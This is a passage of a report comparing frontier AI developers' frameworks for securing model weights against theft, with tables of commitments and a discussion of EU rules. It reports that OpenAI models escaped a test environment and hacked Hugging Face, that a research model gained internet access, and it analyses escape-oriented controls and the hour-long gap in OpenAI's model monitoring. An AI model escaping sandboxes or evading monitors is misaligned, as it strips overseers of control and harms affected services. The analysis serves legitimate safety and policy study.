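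The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, has more precise triggers. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
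|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
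| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

All three High thresholds require security that meets OpenAI's High standard. OpenAI adds safeguards against misuse for biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, it also wants safeguards against misalignment (behaviour the developer didn't intend) before staff use the model on a large scale. Security is the only safeguard OpenAI lists for self-improvement, which suits the danger because a model that speeds up OpenAI's research would do the same for anyone who stole it.

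OpenAI's triggers leave out some dangers that Google's include. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its main categories, partly because it can't fully study them without classified information. If a model could help only with those weapons, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, but its High security standard wouldn't automatically apply. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside the framework, whereas Google recommends Security Level 2+ for harmful manipulation.

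OpenAI wants High security in place during a model's development as well as at release, which is sensible because someone could steal the model before it is released. However, OpenAI normally tests for the capability thresholds shortly before deployment, and tests earlier only if it forecasts a severe risk during development. A model could therefore have High capability for some time before anyone confirmed it.

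OpenAI reduces this problem by starting work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold. After its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, it began planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*.

### The High standard

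OpenAI sets out the High standard in an appendix, under six headings:

- Threat modelling. Staff identify threats from inside and outside the company, and keep the analysis up to date.
- Layered defences. These include physical security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption. OpenAI also adopts "Zero Trust" principles, under which a system checks each request even if it comes from inside the network.
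- Access. Employees can reach only what their jobs require. They log in with multifactor authentication on devices the company manages, and OpenAI logs and reviews their access.
- Development and suppliers. OpenAI tests its code for weaknesses, vets suppliers, and has more than one person approve changes to critical infrastructure.
- Operations. Security staff are on call around the clock. They fix known flaws and run simulated attacks.
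- Audits. Outside auditors regularly check the controls, and OpenAI publishes summaries of the findings.

OpenAI doesn't make entirely clear how binding the list is. It introduces the list with "We will require the following practices", but puts it in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards and warns against treating those as definitive. The introduction is specifically about High models, so it is reasonable to hold OpenAI to the practices.

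AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI companies' safety practices, has criticised the High standard as vague. Some of the requirements are concrete enough for an auditor to check, such as multifactor login for employees, someone on call at night, and outside audits. But any careful technology company would meet these. The wording is looser where the list could demand more of a company with dangerous models. For instance, access must be "strictly limited", but OpenAI sets no maximum number of people and no limit on how much data can leave its network. The list doesn't mention model weights. The closest it comes is a reference to threats "relevant to frontier AI model access or misuse".

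Multifactor login and managed devices would make it harder for the ten-person gang from RAND's OC3 class to break in from outside. If the gang bribed an engineer who already had access to the weights, its success would depend mainly on whether the engineer needed a colleague's approval to copy them. Under the High standard, access "may require additional approvals", so OpenAI could meet the standard without requiring them.

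OpenAI also doesn't say which attackers these practices should stop. Its framework comes closest when it describes the practices as "designed to protect against external and internal adversaries". That phrase covers everyone from amateur hackers to intelligence agencies, and it states an intention without promising success against any of them. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* comes a little closer to naming states when it describes "sophisticated cyber threat actors with strategic aims" who want the company's technology, but it doesn't commit to a level of protection against them.

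OpenAI commits to following a list of security practices for High models, but it doesn't promise that they will prevent theft of the weights. If a foreign government stole a High model's weights, OpenAI could have followed every practice on the list and kept its commitment. One could argue that OpenAI's wording is broader than Anthropic's because it has no exclusions like ASL-3's for targeted state attacks and some insiders, but those exclusions limit a promise of protection that OpenAI hasn't made.

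OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. This is stricter than Google's equivalent exception, which lets Google match the protection of comparable models.

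The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### The promise to halt at Critical

For all three Critical thresholds, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

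AI Lab Watch was only half right when it also objected that OpenAI hadn't specified its response to Critical capability. OpenAI committed to a halt, a firmer response than Google has promised since it removed any mention of a hold from its framework in September 2025, but didn't specify the standard that would end the halt. Under a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard down, even if it hasn't built the controls yet. Elsewhere in the framework, though, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues, so writing the standard shouldn't be enough on its own.

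A halt also doesn't protect the model that triggered it, because that model is already on OpenAI's servers when OpenAI finds that it is Critical, and a thief could take it as easily as before. OpenAI says that Critical models need additional security whether or not it plans to release them, and that its approach will have to withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside and outside the company. The Critical tier is therefore meant to cover both theft and escape, but in 2025 it had no controls for either. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

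### The Frontier Governance Framework

By May 2026 OpenAI had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is OpenAI's official framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of the safety and security framework that developers keep under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

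The security chapter is short, but it is more specific than the Preparedness Framework about protecting weights:

- OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, monitors them, and logs access to them. It gives approval by more than one person as an example of its access controls.
- Only authorised staff can use the interfaces that reach the weights, and OpenAI limits the rate at which they can do so.
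- It screens employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity that could point to an insider.
- It runs models in sandboxes that by default restrict what can leave.

These measures apply to "unreleased" weights, which presumably include those of models that customers can use but not download. Several would hinder the gang. For example, the bribed engineer might need a second person's approval, and the limits on the interface and on outgoing data would slow down copying the file. But OpenAI calls this a non-exhaustive list of its current measures and doesn't commit to keeping any particular one.

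The chapter is less useful as a security tier because it doesn't tie its security measures to levels of capability. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into three tiers, and for cyber attacks and biological weapons the second and third closely follow its High and Critical thresholds. But the same security measures apply to a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon and one that can help an expert invent a worse one, although OpenAI says in general terms that it allocates security resources according to risk. The document also doesn't include the promise to halt development at Critical. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises only not to deploy the model until it has done more to reduce that risk.

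The governance framework covers less extreme harm than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Neither specifies a RAND level or a class of outside attacker. The published governance framework is only a summary for EU purposes, so the full version may be more precise.

### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In July, some of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that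 OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Astra took no part in the hack, but OpenAI was still responding to it when the first worrying test results for Astra came in:

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability. It began to introduce stricter controls and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.
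- On 18 August, it described the new requirements in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The strictest applied to Astra and to all other cyber-related work. Some training and testing of Astra already complied, but many workloads had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to compliant environments. Safety research moved first. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run.
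- On 28 August, it restarted that run.
- On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra was Critical. In tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.
- On 3 September, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's framework requires a halt to development, but the company didn't halt everything. It checked each piece of work against the new requirements and let compliant work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development until the company had the right safeguards, and presents the slowdown as what the framework required.

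Whether this broke the promise depends on when the promise began to apply and whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then. On 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out Critical capability, but it says in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold in that situation. It must have had some security requirements, since it was using them to decide which work to pause, and by 18 August it said it had defined stronger ones and begun to implement them. That could satisfy the promise's literal wording. But OpenAI published only examples of its requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether they amounted to a standard or whether each resumed workload met it.

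Pausing work case by case was arguably better than a complete halt, because it let safety research on the model continue. But it also gave OpenAI more discretion than the framework's wording suggests. The company released its first Critical model less than four weeks after the first warning, without publishing the framework update it had expected to make first. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

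### Theft and escape

In its 7 August announcement, OpenAI listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" among its stricter controls, without explaining what had changed. The release notes in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) are slightly more specific and mention checkpoint encryption. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Encrypting it should prevent someone who copies the file from using the weights, unless they can also get the key.

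The rest of what OpenAI published is mostly about dangers other than weight theft. On 18 August it described security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". On 1 September it named two routes to severe cyber harm that it needed to block: malicious people using Astra, and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. It didn't list theft of the weights as a separate route.

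The safeguards OpenAI described against malicious use of Astra assume that OpenAI still controls the model. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and gives only selected users access to the most advanced cyber abilities. None of these safeguards would stop someone with a stolen copy, so they all depend on protecting the weights. OpenAI said less about that protection than about the other safeguards.

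Some of the controls would nevertheless hinder a thief as well as a model trying to escape:

| Control for Astra | Effect on a thief | Effect on a model trying to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint encryption | A copied file is useless without the key | The same, if the model can't reach the key |
| Isolation from the internet and other internal networks | Closes off many ways in and out | Keeps the model from reaching outside systems |
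| Stronger sandboxes for code | Makes it harder to get from one hacked workload to the weights | Confines the programs the model writes |
| Fewer standing privileges | Leaves fewer accounts worth taking over | Leaves the model fewer permissions to abuse |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | Little, unless the thief works through the model | Detects attempts to break out or steal data |

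This overlap makes sense because a model that has broken into a company's research network is in much the same position as a hacker who has, and isolation can stop both. OpenAI says it designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This aim is easier to test than anything in the High standard, but it doesn't specify how capable an attacker the controls should withstand. It also covers a bribed engineer only if the engineer has to go through the same isolated systems.

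Monitoring is the most detailed part of the new requirements, and almost all of it targets the model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored work uses to run the model. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

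Those two periods add up to an hour, which may be too long to stop a theft already under way. In the invented example of a four-terabyte theft from Anthropic, copying the file over an uncapped connection took about 53 minutes. At that speed, the monitors would catch the theft only after it was over, so OpenAI has to rely on isolation to prevent or at least slow it.

OpenAI soon had to strengthen that isolation. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. At the speed in the earlier example, about 44 gigabytes, or roughly 1 per cent of the file, could leave in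 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, and stopping a model's output might not stop a copying program that was already running, especially one started by a human thief.

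## What do Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and other developers commit to?

Besides Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, nine companies had published a frontier safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found measures for protecting weights in every framework except the South Korean company Naver's. Many of the nine wrote their frameworks to keep a promise made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and some have since revised them to fit new laws. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 grade their protection and name attackers it should stop. Meta grades its protection without specifying the attackers, while xAI lists attackers but has no grades. Amazon has a single threshold in each area of risk and names no class of attacker.

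### Meta's three risk levels

Meta published its first framework in February 2025 and replaced it in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which sorts models by the risk they pose before any safeguards. A model is High if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, such as a small group of moderately skilled people making a known chemical weapon. It is Critical if just continuing to develop it could do so, or if the model would be the essential factor in such a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in the planned release. All other models are "moderate or lower". The scenarios cover cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Meta is still studying nuclear and radiological risks and hasn't set thresholds for them.

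For a High model, Meta commits to tighter limits on access to the weights and to "security protections to prevent their tampering or exfiltration". For a Critical model, it commits to preventing tampering and exfiltration only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Read literally, this is a weaker commitment for the more dangerous model. For example, Meta could keep a Critical model's weights on an ordinary network if it decided that an isolated one would slow its researchers too much.

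The 2025 framework had the same qualifier, but it also limited access to a core research team at High and to a small number of experts at Critical, as METR's extracts show. Meta removed both limits from the table of requirements in 2026. For the security of a Critical model, the table now adds only that the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk oversees the controls. Elsewhere, Meta still expects to restrict access to such a model strictly, which it says would be incompatible with normal development because developers need to work with the model.

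Meta also changed what happens to a Critical model. In 2025 it promised to stop development. Now it may continue if it has put safeguards in place and shown that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version more rigorous. That is fair for testing, but the commitments on weights became less specific. Under the new testing rules, for example, a model that solves at least 75 per cent of the simple hacking exercises in any category, with ten tries at each, counts as High until harder tests show otherwise.

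Meta describes those who might steal its model weights only as "internal and external threat actors". It distinguishes states from other groups, and skilled people from unskilled ones, only when it considers who might misuse a model. It excludes no attackers, so a spy agency and an amateur are equally in scope, and a reader can't tell how hard Meta intends to make theft for either.

The two Meta executives who oversee the controls also assign the risk level, and either can approve a release. An internal governance team reviews compliance, and the board has oversight. With each major release, Meta will publish a report that includes an overview of its weight security, but it doesn't commit to an outside audit of that security. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the updated frameworks of five developers, including Meta and xAI, have "weak teeth" because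 they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to decide. Meta has some numerical thresholds and names its decision-makers, so the lack of an outside audit is the most serious of these criticisms for its weight security.

### Protecting weights that anyone can download

For years Meta released the weights of its best models, the Llama series, for anyone to download. There is no point in stealing public weights, but a developer planning an open release still has reasons to protect them before the release.

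Theft can pre-empt a developer's decision about whether to release a model. Suppose Meta finishes training a model in January, tests it until April, and then decides that it is too dangerous to publish. If someone had copied the weights in February and posted them online, the decision would come too late. An intruder could also alter the weights before release, which would corrupt every copy that people download afterwards. Developers also keep versions they never intend to publish. Meta, for example, tests a "helpful-only" version of its models, which has not been trained to refuse requests and would be more convenient for a thief than the public version.

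After an open release, safety depends on what people can do with the weights, so Meta plans tougher tests for these releases. It considers attackers who fine-tune the model, and it trains the model on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the maximum capability anyone could get from it.

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* describes as a departure from the company's earlier strategy. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model High for chemical and biological risks before safeguards, but concludes that refusals and user monitoring reduce the risk to moderate or lower. On one set of questions about biological weapons, the finished product refused or answered safely 98 per cent of the time, above the 80 per cent that Meta gives as an example of an acceptable score.

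Meta didn't test malicious fine-tuning of Muse Spark because it assumed "a user without access to model weights". Its conclusion that the model was safe to release therefore holds only if nobody steals the weights. Weight security matters much more for this model than for an open Llama model, whose weights anyone could download after release.

The same assumption can affect how well Meta guards a closed model. Meta rates a model partly by how it plans to release it, and the rating determines how much protection the weights get. If the tests don't include fine-tuning, a closed model could be rated moderate and get less protection, even though a thief could fine-tune it into something more dangerous. Meta reduces this problem by testing the helpful-only version, which shows roughly what a thief would have after removing the refusals, though not what further training on dangerous material would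 add. It also counts theft of the weights among the scenarios that can make a model Critical for chemical and biological risks.

Meta briefly describes how it protects Muse Spark. It keeps a central inventory of weights and looks for unregistered copies. It gives each checkpoint a sensitivity score and applies stricter controls to higher-scoring ones. It also limits who can read or change the weights, monitors for theft and tampering, and has staff who study likely attackers. Meta doesn't say how many people have access or which of these controls, if any, it tightened because the model was High.

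Four months later, Meta changed course again and announced that it would focus on open-weight models. It released one called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). Under Meta's framework, a High model needs safeguards that reduce its risk to moderate or lower in the form Meta releases. The safeguards that achieved this for Muse Spark wouldn't be enough for an open model, because the monitoring runs on Meta's servers and people can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Meta would need either a version less capable in chemistry and biology or refusals that reliably survive fine-tuning, which researchers haven't yet achieved.

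Other developers have avoided this difficulty by keeping their best models closed and releasing the weights of less capable ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did this in late 2025, with gpt-oss and Gemma as their open models. Their security tiers therefore apply to different models from the ones they release openly.

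### xAI adds states to its list

xAI, which makes the Grok models, used to set its standard by one kind of attacker. It aimed to prevent theft by a motivated non-state actor. That is no longer the standard. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) says it will maintain a "Security Goal", a document identifying the attackers that its measures are designed to protect against. These include "sophisticated non-state actors, insider threats, state-sponsored actors and other foreseeable actors".

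xAI's list of attackers is one of the broadest any developer has published. Unlike ASL-3, it makes no exceptions for certain insiders or states. But xAI promises less about the attackers it lists. It commits to keeping a document and reviewing it at least once a year, and says its measures are "designed to protect against" these attackers, but doesn't say how often the measures would succeed. The document may be more precise, but xAI doesn't commit to publishing it. If Anthropic is right that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks, xAI's list includes attackers it can't yet keep out.

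xAI's framework has no capability threshold that triggers stronger protection for weights. xAI uses risk tiers to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, but it doesn't attach security measures to them. This gap is significant because xAI writes that frontier models can already give meaningful help with cyber attacks and could speed up the work of advanced persistent threat groups. Under the framework, a future model that helped such groups far more would get the same listed protections as today's models.

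xAI lists these protections in a few lines. It encrypts weights, limits access according to people's roles, and monitors in real time for unauthorised transfers. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, a set of American government requirements for protecting sensitive information on contractors' systems, and backs this up with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which outside auditors examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. This gives xAI a more definite outside check than Meta has, although neither standard was written with model weights in mind.

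xAI also wants to prevent distillation of Grok, particularly from large amounts of the model's written reasoning. It points out that this takes far less computing power than building the original system. Protection against distillation belongs in a policy on theft, because a competitor that can reproduce most of a model's abilities from its answers has less need to steal the file.

### Microsoft and Amazon protect models on their own clouds

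Anthropic's dispute with Habryka arose because other companies own many of the machines that run Claude. Microsoft and Amazon don't have that problem with their own models, because a technician in a Microsoft data centre who steals a Microsoft model is an insider by any definition.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its title with OpenAI's and was updated in February 2026, rates models as low, medium, high or critical risk in three areas: weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy. It also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, but hasn't yet set levels for them. Microsoft screens its most advanced models with general tests of abilities such as reasoning and software engineering, starting during training. Every model it screens this way gets baseline security, and the protection increases with the model's risk rating before safeguards are applied. Microsoft is right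 to use that rating, since a thief gets the model without most of the safeguards.

Microsoft classes a model as high risk if, for instance, it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education in making and delivering a known chemical or biological weapon. Such a model must have security "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". This is one of the clearest statements of scope among these companies. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft doesn't exclude insiders who have access to the weights. It also requires that the security protect against these attackers, while xAI says only what its measures are designed to do.

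Microsoft's examples of what this requires include restricting access to the most capable models' weights to core research, safety and security teams, encrypting the weights, and using several layers of controls in case one fails. They also include having people, from outside the company where appropriate, simulate attempts to steal the weights. These measures would leave RAND's ten-person gang fewer engineers worth bribing. However, the examples don't include requiring a second person's approval before someone copies the weights, so an engineer on the core research team might still be able to copy them alone.

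Microsoft promises "the highest level of security safeguards" for critical models but hasn't defined that level. It says security practices need more work before they can protect such models. The requirements will "likely" include physical limits on how fast data can leave the networks that hold the weights, and hardened workstations much like those Google described in 2024. Microsoft doesn't name states as attackers at any level. It says that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and release until it can. That should cover a critical model whose weights it can't protect, though Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient.

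Microsoft may also rate a model lower if existing tools, including open-weight models, already offer similar help. A powerful open release by Meta or a Chinese developer could therefore lead Microsoft to protect its own models less. That makes sense only if the open model is equally capable in the dangerous area.

Microsoft emphasizes that it owns the infrastructure on which it trains and deploys its models, which it says lets it protect them at every layer from the hardware up. Its framework doesn't describe that hardware. Microsoft refers to general security standards and to RAND's levels as a benchmark, but doesn't say which level it aims for. Executives responsible for AI governance approve each release, and the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. It covers only models that Microsoft has built or heavily fine-tuned, so it excludes the copies of Claude that Microsoft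 hosts for Anthropic.

Amazon gives much more detail about its machines and much less about how protection increases with risk. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from February 2025. Amazon doesn't appear to have replaced it since, although it promised to revisit it at least once a year. Amazon sets one Critical Capability Threshold in each of three areas:

- For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model can guide someone who isn't an expert well enough that they can reliably make and use one.
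- For cyber attacks, it lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.
- For AI research, it can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models.

A model that doubled the speed of AI research but still needed people would not meet the last of these thresholds, whereas Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated research.

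When a model crosses a threshold, Amazon will apply measures "to prevent unauthorized access to model weights" and to the safeguards built around them. It doesn't specify these measures or say which attackers they should stop, and it doesn't exclude any attackers. It lists its existing protections and calls them a baseline for "more advanced security approaches" that it is still designing. Amazon promises not to release the model if its safeguards aren't good enough, but METR doesn't count it among the companies with conditions for halting development. Amazon could therefore keep training a model it can't yet protect, and someone could steal the weights during that time.

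Amazon's existing protections rely on its cloud. It trains and runs its frontier models on Nitro, a system that moves tasks such as storage and networking onto separate, specialised hardware. Amazon says it designed Nitro so that no human can access that hardware or the server's main board, and that outside reviewers have validated this. It separates the people who run its data centres from those who can access the software. It also encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys in a separate service.

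If Nitro works as Amazon describes, it weakens part of Habryka's case. A technician with physical access to an Amazon server would find it much harder to read the weights on it, including Claude's. Nitro offers less assurance if an executive gives the order, because Amazon designs Nitro and could in principle change it. Amazon also says that its Graviton processors encrypt everything in memory, but it doesn't say the same of the AI chips that do most of the computation for a large model.

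Amazon also has controls against insiders with software access. It checks employees' backgrounds and watches for unusual access. Anyone who works with model data must belong to an approved group and log in with a hardware key, and more sensitive operations require two people. Amazon doesn't specify whether copying weights is one of those operations. It encrypts the "local, temporary copies" of model data used for experiments, but doesn't say where staff keep them or whether they can contain a full set of weights.

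Amazon's checks are mostly internal. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team reports to the head of model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel, and senior leaders must approve the safeguards before release. Amazon also publishes some information about its tests when it releases each new model. Its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, for example, refers to an evaluation of its Nova Premier model under these rules.

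### The smaller developers

G42 has the most ambitious levels of any of these companies, at least in how it words them. According to METR's extracts, they are G42's own "Security Mitigation Levels", mapped to capability thresholds for biological and cyber threats. There are four of them, and the numbers don't match RAND's:

- Level 1 is for models with minimal dangerous abilities and needs no new measures.
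- Level 2 should make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious person or organisation could get the weights. G42 includes state-sponsored organisations here.
- Level 3 is for models that approach the ability to help state programmes. It should resist even concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the weights or key algorithms.
- Level 4 should resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the weights.

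G42's top two levels, level 3 ("advanced") and level 4 ("maximum"), have practically the same goal, though level 4 is slightly narrower because its wording leaves out the algorithms. These descriptions would give a security team little help in deciding whether it had moved from level 3 to level 4. Level 2 ("intermediate") is surprisingly strict. Its goal is to make theft by a state-sponsored group highly unlikely, which is more than Anthropic promises for its current models.

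Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, based its measures on RAND's report. It will introduce them when it sees evidence that its models are proficient in cyber attacks, AI research, self-replication or assisting with biological weapons. The measures are meant to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". Magic is one of the few developers that aim to protect against states, but it doesn't say whether a more capable model, a date or a larger budget would trigger that protection.

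Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, applies a set of core security controls regardless of whether its models have dangerous capabilities. These controls, which include monitoring its network and employees' devices, are meant to protect its models and data from threats such as malware, phishing and insiders. METR notes that Cohere's framework emphasises risks in particular domains rather than catastrophes alone. This approach may suit a company whose models are well behind the frontier, but the framework doesn't specify when Cohere should improve its security if its models catch up.

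According to METR, NVIDIA's framework includes measures for protecting weights and conditions for halting development, but lacks the capability thresholds that most other frameworks use. It assigns models to risk categories based on their capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Naver's framework covers loss of control and misuse and has conditions for withholding a release, but METR found no measures to protect weights. Naver could therefore meet its commitments by withholding a dangerous model from the public, even if the model's weights were poorly protected.

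### Leading Chinese developers

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index of developers' frameworks, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in late 2025, none of them Chinese. It listed Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI as having signed the Seoul commitments but not yet published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in neither group. So none of these five had a published framework with a commitment on weight security. The French developer Mistral hadn't published a framework either.

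The lack of a published commitment to protect model weights matters less for an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1 once it has been released. It matters more for models that a developer keeps to itself, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max, and for any model during the months between training and release. These companies may protect such models well, but outsiders don't know what level of protection they are aiming for.

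### The commitments by company

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored all 12 frameworks on risk management as a whole, found many commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. It also calculated that a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, just by adopting the best practices its peers already use. A developer could likewise improve its commitments on weight security by combining Microsoft's link between risk and protection with xAI's inclusion of states, and by describing its hardware as fully as Amazon does.

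| Company | What triggers stronger protection | Protection and attackers | What the framework leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (April 2026) | High or Critical risk before safeguards | Tighter access and measures to prevent theft and tampering by "internal and external threat actors", but at Critical only if feasible and practicable | How capable an attacker it should stop; any outside security audit |
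| xAI (June 2026) | Nothing; one standard for all models | Encryption, access limits and monitoring, designed against non-state groups, insiders and state-sponsored attackers | Stronger protection for more dangerous models |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | High or critical risk before safeguards | At high risk, protection from most cybercrime groups and insiders | The standard for critical models; state attackers |
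| Amazon (February 2025) | One threshold each for weapons, cyber attacks and AI research | Measures to prevent unauthorised access to weights, built on its cloud security | Which attackers it should stop; the extra measures at a threshold |
| G42 | Capability thresholds for biological and cyber threats | Four levels, with state-sponsored groups in scope from level 2 | A clear difference between levels 3 and 4 |
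| Magic | Evidence of proficiency in any of four dangerous areas | Theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and eventually for states | When protection from states begins |
| Cohere | Nothing based on dangerous capabilities | Core controls against common cyber threats and insiders | Stronger protection for more dangerous models |
| NVIDIA | No capability thresholds, by METR's count | Some measures to protect weights, by METR's count | The capability level at which a model needs more protection |
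| Naver | Nothing for weights | None for weights, by METR's count | Weight security as a whole |
| Zhipu AI | No framework by late 2025 | None published in a framework | Everything |
| MiniMax | No framework by late 2025 | None published in a framework | Everything |
| 01.AI | No framework by late 2025 | None published in a framework | Everything |
| DeepSeek | No framework by late 2025 | None published in a framework | Everything |
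| Alibaba | No framework by late 2025 | None published in a framework | Everything |

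## What do laws, codes and general security standards add?

Many of the developers' frameworks exist because governments asked for them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, promised to publish frameworks and to invest in cybersecurity and insider safeguards for their unreleased weights, but they didn't say how strong that protection should be. The European Union and California have since written weight security into binding rules, and New York's will take effect in January 2027. None of these rules specifies a RAND level, though a draft of the EU's apparently did.

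### How the EU lost its SL3 minimum

The EU's AI Act requires companies to protect their most advanced models, and the machines they run on, with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out what that means. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show this some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the underlying rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

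Independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out in March 2025. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, written afterward for an imaginary company that wanted to follow that draft, requires the company's security to meet "at least RAND SL3 security goals", with stricter requirements for riskier models. If METR interpreted the draft correctly, every company that signed the Code would have had to aim to stop the ten-person gang and a dishonest employee.

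The final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, has no such minimum. Each company instead defines a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These have to include:

- non-state attackers from outside the company
- insiders
- "other expected threat actors", given what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do.

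RAND's report now appears only as an example of guidance. A company has to tell the EU's AI Office how far its security follows relevant standards or such guidance, but doesn't have to reach any particular level.

In August 2025, METR changed its sample to match, removing SL3 from the summary and keeping it only in some example tiers, which it says the Code doesn't prescribe. For models that can automate AI research, METR had suggested "SL4+" security, while noting that nobody had developed the necessary measures. It now suggests SL3 or higher, although the tier now starts at less capable models.

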